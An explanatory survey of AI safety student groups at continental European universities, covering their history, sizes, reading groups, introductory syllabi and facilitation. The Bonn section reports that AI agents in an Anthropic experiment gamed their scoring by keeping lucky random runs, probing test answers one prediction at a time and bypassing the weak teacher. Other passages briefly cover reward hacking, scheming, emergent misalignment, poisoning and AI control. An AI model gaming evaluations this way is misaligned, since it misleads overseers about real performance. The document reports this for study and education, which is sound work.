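# AI safety student groups at continental European universities

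## What an AI safety student group is, and where the continental ones are

An AI safety student group is a university club whose members study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI safety, the field they hope to enter, includes technical work on how developers build and test AI systems, and governance work on rules and institutions. Most groups run a reading group, which meets regularly to discuss papers, and a fixed-length introductory course. Some also offer talks, supervised research or hackathons (short, intensive project competitions).

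In 2023, Jan Wehner, then a master's student in computer science and an organiser in Delft, explained a simple version of the central worry in *Humans of TU Delft*, in the university magazine Delta. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. If they reward a program for a high score in a video game, it may learn to exploit a bug that raises the score instead of learning to play. This is harmless in a game, but Wehner feared that the same mismatch could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system that is very effective at reaching its goals. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of making a system pursue what its developers intend.

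Groups differ in the range of topics they cover. AI Safety Gothenburg concentrates on systems far more powerful than today's, and asks how to prevent their theft and how to avoid a race between companies and countries. AI Safety Initiative Groningen also covers harms that AI already causes, and its discussion groups discuss labour and democracy too.

Student groups mainly do field-building, which means bringing people into a research or policy field and training them. They rarely try to compete in research with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many have ties to a local chapter of effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Safe AI Lausanne, for example, is a commission of EA Lausanne, an association at the city's two universities.

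### A syllabus from Cambridge

The model spread with a reading list called AGI Safety Fundamentals, written in January 2021 by Richard Ngo, who was a governance researcher at OpenAI by the following year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks.) EA Cambridge, the chapter at the English university, ran an online course on the list and encouraged other groups to teach it locally, in small groups called cohorts that met weekly for discussion. The course later became AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact, which grew out of EA Cambridge, took it over.

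In the spring term of 2022, nine university groups taught the syllabus, none of them in continental Europe: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Mila in Montreal, MIT, Harvard and Stanford. Around 16 groups ran AI safety activities of any size at the time, all in Britain or North America, and by November there were about 30. These counts depend on which groups organisers know about, so a little-known reading group like the one in Zurich could easily be left out. By autumn 2025, a single support scheme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it.

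A new group still depends on an unusual student. Chin and Rodskog (2026) wrote in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* that a founder must know about AI safety without a campus group to introduce them to it, know that support exists, and be willing to put in a great deal of time and accept the discomfort of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. By their count, only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have a group, so the gaps are not unique to continental Europe.

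Founders also borrow each other's wording. The Delft AI Safety Initiative aims to "empower students and academics" to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and the groups in Aachen and Würzburg adopted the phrase almost word for word.

### What counts as a student group

An AI safety student group is run by bachelor's, master's or doctoral students at one university. It mainly serves people at that university, and it exists to teach AI safety and help people find work in the field. For example, students at Saarland University lead AI Safety Saarland. They launched it in autumn 2025 with a talk by Jan Kirchner, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and plans for a fellowship, a research programme and events. A group still counts if people outside the university can take part. AI Safety Aachen is student-led, and anyone can attend its events for free. AI Safety Bergen, a student organisation in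 Norway, includes professionals and "concerned citizens" as members.

General AI societies attract similar students but have a different purpose. KTH AI Society, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, helps members find internships and jobs, teaches machine learning and holds hackathons with companies. It also runs a think tank on AI's applications and social implications, but its programme is mainly about helping students get into the field. Students at AITU, the equivalent society at the IT University of Copenhagen, read one paper a week from across AI. The student paper club at Umeå University in northern Sweden is broader still and puts discussion across disciplines ahead of technical expertise. Any of these groups may cover safety papers. The *BLISS Reading Group*, run by BLISS Berlin, held a whole series on technical alignment that ended in February 2026. Its meetings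 during the series may have resembled a safety group's, but its general subject is machine learning.

City meetups also cover AI safety, but they serve residents in general rather than students specifically. AI Safety Berlin describes itself in *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* as a network of Berliners who work in research, policy and field-building. Berlin had an open meetup by July 2022, when Coco Boegel invited anyone interested to join about five people who did alignment research in their free time.

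Students in a professor's seminar answer to a teacher and usually earn credit. The mAI alignment lab's *teaching* at the University of Bonn in the winter of 2025/26 included a two-part alignment course worth 9 ECTS (European study credits), with weekly readings, a project and a six-page report. A student group might offer similar content, but the obligations are quite different.

National organisations work across many universities. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) started in January 2026. It runs a research incubator for people in cities without a group and is helping groups form in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* recounts that in France, students from the four écoles normales supérieures, which are selective state colleges, founded EffiSciences and worked nationally from the start. EffiSciences later gave rise to CeSIA, the French Center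 for AI Safety. An organisation with a national remit is not a student group in the sense used here, even if students founded it.

Several well-known groups do not fit the definition well. Munich Artificial Intelligence Alignment describes itself as a Munich-based hub for research, coworking and reading, and mentions neither students nor either of the city's large universities. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory that gives each group one line and an activity label, listed it as "inactive" in spring 2026. It shares the acronym MAIA with MIT AI Alignment, a student group that reports more than 300 active members, so the two are easily confused. *Munich, Bavaria "If Anyone Builds It" reading group* (hilll, 2025) announced a reading group on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 28 January 2026 at an address in the city. Only community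 groups are on record in Munich, and none is run by students.

Stockholm AI Safety is a public meetup rather than a student group. It holds discussions, talks and socials every other Wednesday and invites researchers, developers, policymakers and anyone else who is curious. KTH, also in Stockholm, has a student group, but it is not a safety group.

At the University of Southern Denmark, the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab runs *AI Safety Readings*, which are open to people of any background. The sessions in early 2026 covered papers on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Students would get much the same thing there as in Lausanne or Aachen, but the organiser is a research lab, and people join by writing to an academic. This affects how long a group lasts, because student organisers graduate every few years, while a lab has permanent staff.

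Zurich AI Safety is the hardest group to classify. It teaches students and has relied on volunteers, but it has always included researchers and professionals, and it looks more and more like a city organisation with a student group inside it. In 2026 it advertised for its first full-time director, who would also advise experienced staff at companies such as Google and IBM.

### Delft, Amsterdam and Zurich

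The Delft group was about four months old when Delta interviewed Wehner in April 2023, so it started near the end of 2022. Three master's students and two bachelor's students ran it, and Wehner estimated that 20 to 30 people were actively engaged. The group was already teaching its introductory course for the second time, had held two hackathons, and met weekly to study a single topic in more depth. According to *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023), which collected figures from the organisers of the Dutch groups, 48 people had completed Delft's course and 55 had attended its hackathons by November 2023. Delft accounted for about three quarters of the 74 hackathon attendances across the five groups that supplied figures.

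Leonard Bereska and several other PhD students at the University of Amsterdam founded its AI safety group in September 2023, after the rapid progress of language models and an open letter about AI risk gave them what Bereska called a "wake-up call". A year later, Stoop (2024) reported in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, an article for the university's magazine, Folia, that the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students. Bereska had expected researchers to join and was surprised by how many students did. The group had also persuaded lecturers to include AI safety in their courses.

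The Amsterdam group probably began some teaching before its formal start, since HenningB and Herbert report 20 course completions there by November 2023, only two months after the founding. The other possibility is that the first cohorts finished very quickly. The figure of 60 members is not directly comparable with Delft's 20 to 30, because Wehner counted active people and Stoop did not say what made someone a member.

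PhD students no longer dominate the leadership. AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* lists a director and two co-directors, one of them a master's student in AI, and an adviser who previously helped coordinate the Delft group. The group says it is affiliated with the university and that its members include professionals. In February 2026 it was taking applications for a technical course and a governance course.

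Zurich's group began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment. From 2022 it added speaker events, community gatherings and teaching. According to an early profile, it involved students, researchers and professionals, and offered an introductory course every semester, a seminar on recent papers and joint research projects. By early 2026 the group had been renamed Zurich AI Safety and had a team of seven volunteers. Its largest event so far, the Zurich AI Safety Day on 27 September 2025, drew more than 350 applications and over 200 participants, with representatives of more than 20 organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

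Those numbers are for conferences, and they come from a job advertisement, where the advertiser had every reason to show momentum. Attendance on an ordinary evening is lower. In spring 2026, 16 people attended a session of the city's *Paper Reading Group* on Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

### The other groups

The directory, which Alignment Ecosystem Development updated on 30 March 2026, lists about twenty groups that are each linked to one continental university. The table covers fourteen cities, including some where a search for a student group finds something else. "By" marks the earliest dated evidence of a group whose founding date is unknown. "Directory" means the directory's activity label from spring 2026, which is a rough guide because it doesn't include attendance or the date of the last meeting.

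| City | University or type of group | Founded | Activities | Last sign of activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | | | | |
| Lausanne | EPFL and University of Lausanne: Safe AI Lausanne | Not known | Reading group, short course, panels | Course session on 16 April |
| **Netherlands** | | | | |
| Groningen | University of Groningen: AI Safety Initiative Groningen | By November 2023 | Courses, hackathons, talks, research groups | Directory: very active |
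| Utrecht | Utrecht University | By November 2023 | BlueDot Impact courses, research talks | Directory: very active |
| Eindhoven | Local university group | By November 2023 | Courses, hackathons | Directory: active |
| Tilburg | Tilburg University | By November 2023 | Introductory course, discussions | Directory: active |
| **Germany** | | | | |
| Aachen | RWTH Aachen: AI Safety Aachen | Not known | Courses, hackathons, discussions | Directory: very active |
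| Bonn | University of Bonn: reading group from a research lab | February 2025 | Paper discussions | Session on 12 May |
| Saarbrücken | Saarland University: AI Safety Saarland | Autumn 2025 | Talks, fellowship, research programme | Directory: active |
| Berlin | City network: AI Safety Berlin | Not known | Talks, coworking, occasional hackathons | Directory: very active |
| **Sweden** | | | | |
| Gothenburg | Chalmers: AI Safety Gothenburg | Not known | Fortnightly workshops | Directory: active |
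| Lund | No group in the directory | – | – | – |
| **France** | | | | |
| Paris | Sorbonne Université: Pôle Sécurité de l'IA | Not known | Not known | Directory: active |
| **Italy** | | | | |
| Turin | University of Turin: one organiser on record | Not known | Not known | None |
| **Hungary** | | | | |
| Budapest | National group: AI Safety Hungary | Not known | Courses, events, hackathons, mentoring | Directory: very active |

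The Netherlands has the densest cluster of groups. Besides Amsterdam, Delft and the four Dutch cities in the table, the directory lists Maastricht, Nijmegen and Rotterdam. By November 2023, organisers had reported 40 course completions in Groningen, 35 in Utrecht and 19 in Tilburg, and the total including Delft and Amsterdam was 162. These are the organisers' own figures, and they don't include how many people started. The same groups were trying out a monthly national forum, where they planned to set up working groups on shared problems such as the lack of anything to do after the introductory course. By the second meeting it was clear that members had no time for working groups, so they used the forum to exchange information instead.

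The size of these groups is hard to judge from outside. AI Safety Gothenburg has 213 members on the events site Meetup and AI Safety Aachen has 47, but joining there takes one click and requires no commitment. Attendance is a better measure where it is available. In Lausanne, the *AI Safety Fellowship*, a course of four sessions in March and April 2026, had 16 attendees on its event page, and Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group*, which began the same March, had 7. AI Safety Utrecht's *AISU Safety Research Talk*, at which a research fellow from Anthropic opened the group's next course, drew 62 people, online or in person. The smaller groups probably get between 5 and 20 people at regular events and more for an outside speaker, but this is a guess because so few publish attendance.

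Bonn has plenty of AI safety activity but no settled student group. At some point EA Bonn announced a spin-off that would meet every two weeks to discuss AI safety papers, but it had not yet worked out the details. On 19 February 2025 the mAI alignment lab started a separate reading group at the university. The session of 12 May 2026 in the table, announced as the Lamarr Institute's *AI Safety Reading Group*, appears to continue the lab's series. SAIGE lists Bonn among the cities where it is helping to set up a new local group in 2026, which suggests that EA Bonn's spin-off either faded or stayed small.

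The evidence for student groups in Paris and Turin is thin. The Sorbonne group has an entry but no website. A student at Turin praised the Pathfinder Fellowship for its advice and resources, which implies a group but doesn't show what it did or whether it still meets. AI Safety Hungary is much easier to document, but it serves students and professionals across the country, so it belongs with the national organisations.

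Some groups have become inactive. The directory lists the Uppsala group as inactive because its original organiser no longer had time for it. AI Safety Würzburg, which described itself in the same terms as Aachen, is also inactive, while Aachen and a group in Tübingen are both "very active". SAIGE gives "volatile student initiatives" as a reason for having a national body. Its director was looking for funders at the time and so had a reason to stress this volatility, but the Uppsala case supports the description. People who leave a group sometimes stay in the field. The founder of AI Safety Saarland now has a leading role at SAIGE, which is adapting the Saarland research programme for the rest of Germany.

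### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden has one clearly active student group, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The Uppsala group is dormant, the directory lists none at Lund, and the Stockholm group is a public meetup, so most Swedish students have no safety group at their own university.

Copenhagen has no student-run safety group on record either, though the subject does get attention there. AI Safety Danmark holds a regular online reading group open to people anywhere in the country. On 28 February 2026 the Copenhagen meetup group for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten ran the *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI—Conference*, an afternoon and evening event for people who want to reduce existential risk from AI. Organisers planned the Danish AI Safety Conference, the first national event on the topic, for late August, with 60 free places and speakers from the universities of Copenhagen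 and Southern Denmark. It built on three smaller community gatherings, and its registration page lists the same address in the suburb of Brøndby as the February event.

Academics organise much of Copenhagen's other AI safety activity. A2S2, a winter school on alignment and safety, took place in Frederiksberg from 20 to 23 January 2026 and offered early-career researchers 2.5 ECTS credits. The Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence planned its *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* at the University of Copenhagen for 1 and 2 October 2026, to bring together scholars who study and criticise the AI safety field, including the tensions between its communities. A student in Copenhagen can thus earn credit in AI safety, hear researchers lecture on it and meet others who worry about it, but the city has no term-time course that students run for other students.

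## Reading groups

Unlike an introductory course, a reading group has no planned end and no syllabus covering the basics in order. People can usually join at any meeting, but organisers tend to pick recent papers, so newcomers may struggle without some background. These groups can last a long time. The notice for *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* describes a weekly online group, not run by students, whose host summarises a text for about half an hour. The members then discuss it and choose the next week's reading.

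Some groups fall between the two formats. BLISS, a student organisation at the Technical University of Berlin, reads a paper every week without a fixed end, but it arranges the papers in short series. Craig Dickson led the series on technical alignment, which started on 8 December 2025 and was close to a course for anyone who came every week. It began with OpenAI's 2022 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Later sessions covered ways that training can go wrong. In a January session, the group read about a program that had learned to navigate to a goal and kept going to the old location after researchers moved it. The last paper was on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained only to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

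A group's name is only a rough guide to what its members read. BLISS returned to alignment in April 2026 with three more papers, but the third was about a different kind of alignment, namely whether brains and neural networks represent the same things in similar ways. Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Reading Group*, which preceded the group that started in March 2026, spent a session on diffusion language models, an alternative way of generating text that the organisers chose because it looked technically promising.

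### The organiser's choices

In *How to run a high-energy reading group*, Tessa A (2021), who ran a biosecurity group in California, describes a typical bad meeting of six people, where two have skimmed the text, two haven't opened it, and nobody knows what to ask. Her remedies depend on how much preparation the organiser can expect. Two people can just talk, because neither can hide being unprepared. In a group of up to about six, each person can take a role, such as summarising the text or bringing a question. For up to about 15 people, she recommends a single presenter who assumes that most of the others have only skimmed the text. The last option is to read short sections together in silence and stop to discuss them.

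Discussions at Zurich AI Safety often have a presenter. Co-author Alex Lloyd presented an Apollo Research paper on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals). The organisers recommended, but did not require, reading at least part of it beforehand. For Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, they suggested reading four sections and promised a summary before the discussion. Another session combined ongoing research by Isaia Gisler with a published paper on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on traits through apparently unrelated data.

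Having an author in the room also helps keep criticism fair. One reader pointed out in reply to Tessa A. that journal clubs can slip into attacking papers unfairly, because the author isn't there to defend the method and the presenter may have misunderstood it. But authors are unlikely to be the harshest critics of their own work.

Few groups can get a paper's author for every session, so someone else has to prepare the discussion. At the University of Southern Denmark's AI Safety & Interpretability Lab, eight people presented or were due to present the nine papers scheduled from February to April 2026. Safe AI Lausanne's earlier group relied less on a presenter. Members wrote questions in a shared document and cleared up what they hadn't understood before discussing the paper's strengths and weaknesses. BLISS gives people questions to consider in advance. Before a session on models that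 can describe behaviour they picked up in training, the hosts asked whether such models could flag their own misalignment, or whether self-awareness would make deception easier.

Groups also differ in how much they expect people to know. ZAIS's *Paper Discussion Group* in Zurich recommends some experience in machine learning and some background in AI security, and suggests that people compare their knowledge with the syllabus of an alignment course. Anyone who has finished the city's introductory course should be ready. The group drops this recommendation for some topics. For a debate on whether to pause frontier AI development, it set no technical requirement and asked people to pick one of five optional readings. Safe AI Lausanne opened its fortnightly group to everyone, but told newcomers that some background in modern AI would help.

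Students run the groups in Lausanne and at BLISS. Researchers appear to run the Bonn group, judging by the location of its May 2026 session. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research institute, announced it for the building where Florian Mai, who leads the mAI alignment lab, has an office.

Meeting weekly lets a group keep up with new papers, but it requires presenters and preparation time every week. Lausanne's fortnightly schedule halves that work. The Danish group aims to meet every Monday but scheduled ten sessions in the thirteen weeks from early February to late April.

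### A session in Bonn

The Bonn organisers scheduled a one-hour session on an Anthropic paper for 12 May 2026, in a seminar room and on Zoom. The paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves.

The research addresses a worry that people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model stand in for the human supervisor and teach a stronger one. Here, the weak model had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one about four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

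Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model gets 65% right after learning from the teacher instead, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

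Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent started from a different research direction, came up with methods, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that AI can already automate this kind of research, as long as a computer can score the results.

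A newcomer would need to know how a model learns from labelled examples and why researchers test it on data it hasn't trained on. They would also need to understand reward hacking, which is what the program does in Wehner's video-game example. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the same work more plainly and would be an easier first read.

The organisers published no discussion questions, but the paper raises several, including how far to trust the 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they tried many random starting points and kept those that happened to score well. They also worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a separate coding task, they ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted these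 tricks, but they had chosen the chat task for the main result because it was harder to game. The best method also worked on maths and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, while another leading method worked on maths but failed on coding. The result is therefore probably not just a product of these tricks, but 0.97 is likely too high.

The group could also ask whether the contest was fair. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

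A group can also discuss whether the methods work outside the experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they drew out the large model's judgements badly. A sceptic could reply that the method had exploited quirks of the small models and their data, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to do this. Later evidence is more encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) reports that the strongest methods found by such agents significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy.

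For students considering a research career, the most practical question is what would be left for them to do. Three weeks before the Bonn session, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in *Import AI 454* when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively (Clark, 2026). He saw proposing directions as the only meaningful role people had played in the work. Without assigned directions, the agents in the experiment crowded into a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly, so the human contribution mattered. But the directions were deliberately vague, and the authors question whether research needs good taste rather than just a variety of starting points. They expect people to spend more of their time designing tests that agents can't cheat.

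If a presenter spent half the hour explaining the experiment, the group would have time to discuss one or two of these questions properly.

### Depth and access

Groups that read technical papers can examine the evidence in more detail, but they lose people who can't follow it. Organisers can make sessions easier to join by requiring less preparation, less prior knowledge, or both. Zurich's paper sessions require little preparation, but a newcomer to machine learning would still be unable to follow them.

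Safe AI Lausanne tried to do without preparation in its *AI Safety Fellowship* of spring 2026. The organisers advertised it as a "technical reading group", but it was a short introductory course taught like one, with four sessions and a set text, the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook by the French centre CeSIA. Participants read for the first 40 minutes of each 90-minute session and then discussed the text. Dinner was free and there was no homework. The first week covered why alignment differs from ordinary debugging, and the second covered the limits of RLHF and "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. The third covered models that learn a different goal from the one their developers intended, and might hide it. The last was on supervising stronger models, including the weak-to-strong problem from the Bonn paper.

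The format comes from groups in the United States. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how organisers at Harvard and MIT taught AGI Safety Fundamentals in eight two-hour meetings, with all the core reading done in the room. The organisers thought participants understood more and had better discussions than when the Harvard group had assigned the reading as homework. Xander123, who helped run the Harvard group, wrote that reading in person "creates a super low barrier to showing up". Slow readers took about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so facilitators printed extra texts for people who finished early. Long discussions could also use up the time for the next reading. Harvard participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but about 40% of people dropped out and only about 65% answered the final survey, so the rating probably over-represents those who liked it.

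Lausanne's version took six hours over four sessions, including two hours and 40 minutes of reading, against 16 hours in the American version. This is enough to learn the main terms and arguments, but not to examine an experiment as closely as the Bonn paper requires. Participants needed no knowledge of AI safety, but the organisers assumed that they understood reward functions, optimisation and training loops. They also asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three sessions. Although the organisers welcomed everybody, the fellowship therefore suited busy engineering students better than students of law or history.

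Sign-ups roughly indicate whether the format attracted people. The events site Luma labels its figures "Went", but it already showed 16 for the fellowship on 12 April, before the last session on 16 April. Luma's figures, including the 16 given earlier for Zurich's session on Claude Mythos Preview, are therefore best read as registrations. Attendance was probably lower, since people often sign up for free events and don't come.

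| Group | Session | Date | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Training models not to scheme, with a co-author | Not known | 23 |
| Zurich | Subliminal learning | Not known | 12 |
| Zurich | Risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 |
| Zurich | Debate on pausing AI | Spring 2026 | 17 |
| Lausanne | Fortnightly reading group | From 18 March 2026 | 7 |
| Lausanne | Four-session fellowship | 19 March to 16 April 2026 | 16 |
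| BLISS | Human feedback | 8 December 2025 | 17 |
| BLISS | Constitutional AI (a model corrects itself using written principles) | 15 December 2025 | 7 |
| BLISS | Goal misgeneralisation | 19 January 2026 | 18 |
| BLISS | Causes of emergent misalignment | 27 April 2026 | 18 |
| BLISS | Models that describe their own behaviour | 4 May 2026 | 23 |
| BLISS | World models (not a safety topic) | 18 May 2026 | 25, sold out |

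Bonn's organisers used a mailing list and published no count.

The two Lausanne programmes make the best comparison because Safe AI Lausanne ran both at EPFL, in the same weeks and at the same time of the evening. The fellowship had more than twice as many registrations as the reading group. Having no homework may have helped, but so may the free dinner, the beginner's syllabus or the shorter run of four sessions. In Zurich, the debate on pausing AI, which had no knowledge requirement, had 17 registrations, while the technical sessions had between 12 and 23. This gives little reason to think that dropping the requirement is enough to attract many more people. The debate may have attracted different people, but we can't tell from the number of registrations.

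## The introductory course taught in local cohorts

Many groups teach an introductory course that covers the basics people need to follow paper sessions like those in Zurich and Bonn. Members of a cohort start together and work through the same syllabus, so newcomers don't have to catch up with people who have attended for months.

The design dates from the first AGI Safety Fundamentals courses, which *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes. The organisers put four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning and safety in each group. Participants did the core reading and one of two exercises every week, then met a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half of the course covered the reasons to worry about AGI, and the second half covered technical proposals. After week 7, participants had several weeks to work on a project of their own, which they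 presented at a final session. Today's courses differ in length and reading list but mostly keep this order.

### From sign-up to certificate

Organisers first have to find participants. In 2025, groups that joined AI Safety Collab, a shared programme for local groups, copied a standard application form, made advertisements from templates and publicised the course in their own city. Groningen's group, AISIG, fits its course into the university calendar. Its announcement *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* gave students until 30 October 2023 to sign up for a course starting with the next teaching block.

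The organisers then decide whom to admit. Groningen's group selects for commitment and a range of perspectives, according to AISIG's *Courses*. AIS Collab Germany, a national programme for students and professionals, accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024.

Organisers then sort people into cohorts, usually of about 5 to 10. The main constraint is finding an hour when everyone is free. After two rounds, the German organisers recommended asking about availability on the application form and building groups around shared time slots. Many programmes also have separate technical and governance tracks. In Groningen, the technical cohort suits students from technical subjects and the governance cohort suits law students, but students may join either one.

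A typical week in Groningen involves two to four hours of reading and a two-hour discussion or interactive tutorial. German participants reported preparing for about 135 minutes a week in one round and 145 in the next, within the two to three hours the organisers had announced.

Many courses end with a project. In Groningen the project is part of the course, while in most of the Collab's rounds it was an optional four-week extra. BlueDot Impact has made it a separate programme with its own application. People who don't code can write a blog post instead, as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* explains.

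Participants who finish usually get a certificate, and Groningen's group added a free book in 2023. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the usual conditions for courses that use its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Participants must attend at least 80% of the sessions, which allows one absence in an eight-session course. They must also read the text, take part in discussions, and submit a project or make an equivalent contribution.

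### A syllabus week by week

AI Safety Amsterdam teaches from BlueDot's curriculum. The current online version, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes six weeks at about five hours a week, including a two-hour discussion with around eight people. Participants should know roughly how developers train a language model, and can take a two-hour online course first if they don't. The lesson titles and reading times below come from BlueDot's *The technical challenge with AI*.

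Week 1 introduces the technical problem. Developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, so they can't be sure the model learned what they wanted.

Week 2 covers safer training and has the most reading of any week, at nearly three and a half hours. One method is to filter the training data so that a model never sees, for example, instructions for making a weapon. Another is to reward good answers, using human ratings (RLHF) or written principles (constitutional AI). Participants also learn the limits of these methods. *Technical AI Safety*, a summary by someone who took the course in 2025, mentions Anthropic's finding that a small amount of malicious data can affect models of any size.

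Week 3 covers evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The main distinction is between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model might be able to write a computer virus but refuse every request for one. Participants then pick Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour studying how that company tests for safety.

In week 4, participants study interpretability. If researchers could read a model's internal processes, they might catch deception that isn't visible in its answers. Participants spend two hours of the week's 2 hours and 35 minutes on how researchers do this in practice.

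Week 5 starts from the assumption that some harmful system will get through. Participants learn about AI control, which means limiting what a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, for example by having another system monitor it. They also study the "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker has to complete, and look for one that defenders could block.

Week 6, the last week, is largely careers advice. Each participant chooses a focus and writes a one-page plan, and the remaining lessons are about jobs and fellowships.

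The broader *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) begins with the evidence that models become more capable and more general as developers use more data and computing power. It then divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, and systemic problems that arise when AI interacts with markets, politics or other complex systems. The chapter on strategies argues for several layers of safeguards, since any one could fail. A governance chapter covers controls on chips and data, companies' own safety policies, national laws and international agreements.

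Four of the nine chapters cover technical problems that also come up in BlueDot's course or in the Lausanne fellowship: evaluations, specification, oversight of stronger systems, and interpretability. The chapter on generalisation describes how a model might keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong goal. It also describes how this differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new data because it failed to learn the general skill.

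The Atlas runs to more than 600 pages, according to its early 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, *AI Safety Atlas*. Reading all of it in eight weeks would mean covering more than 75 pages a week, so organisers of short courses have to leave most of it out. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. They asked for more diagrams and clearer connections between ideas, and facilitators needed better materials for running discussions.

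### What a facilitator does

A facilitator leads the discussion but doesn't normally lecture. They ask good questions, explain technical points when people get stuck, and give quieter members a chance to speak. They can use ready-made plans for much of their preparation. In 2024, BlueDot's facilitators copied each week's activities from *Template Session Plans* (2024) into the cohort's shared document. BlueDot asked them to do this just before each session because it kept improving the activities during the course. Groups teaching the course independently could also use the plans.

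AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* gives the most detailed account of a facilitator's work. It dates from when BlueDot's course had eight weeks of discussion and four of project work. Facilitators spent about five hours on each discussion week: two reviewing the material, two in the session, and one on preparation and follow-up. During the project phase, they only held shorter check-ins.

Before the course, BlueDot spent two weeks training facilitators in leading groups rather than in AI safety. Each week, the facilitators studied alone for two hours and then joined a two-hour discussion with BlueDot staff. BlueDot's facilitators had received less training in early 2023, when the trainers who later wrote *What we learned from training EA community members* gave them two 90-minute online sessions. The same trainers later taught EA organisers, who wanted to get better at noticing discomfort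 in a group and restarting stalled discussions.

AI Safety Fundamentals required facilitators to know the curriculum and to have worked in a relevant area such as machine learning research or public policy. It paid them £1,180 per group, or roughly £27 to £40 an hour. Local groups can rarely match this. A student facilitator's only qualification may be having taken the course the year before, and AI Safety Collab told a prospective volunteer before its winter 2026 round that it couldn't pay anyone. It does offer training, and *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) describes the programme's approach as "peer facilitation". A student who learned the material recently may remember what was confusing about it, but will find it harder to answer questions beyond the reading.

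### Running the course alone or together

The Delft and Groningen groups have run the whole course themselves, recruiting participants, finding facilitators and choosing what to teach. Both started with the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus. AISIG, the Groningen group, runs its course without the university's involvement, and for 2024–25 it replaced that syllabus with *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a course by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The group wanted to cover malicious use, accidents during development, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI too much, as well as misalignment and loss of control. It planned extra technical sessions on complex systems and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), and extra case studies for the governance cohort.

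AI Safety Amsterdam takes its curriculum from BlueDot and supplies its own facilitators. In February 2026 it was recruiting facilitators and participants through the same form. Using BlueDot's curriculum gives the group less freedom, but its students don't have to replace outdated readings or invent activities. The arrangement differs little from Delft's early course, which also used a central reading list. Groups vary in how far they adapt the borrowed material.

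The third option is to share the administration. In spring 2024, AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety Courses* advertised an alignment course and a governance course, which the group was hosting as part of an initiative of over 20 groups worldwide. The group had also worked alone. CeSIA lists two earlier courses in Gothenburg, one of eight weeks and one of twelve, that tested material for what became the Atlas.

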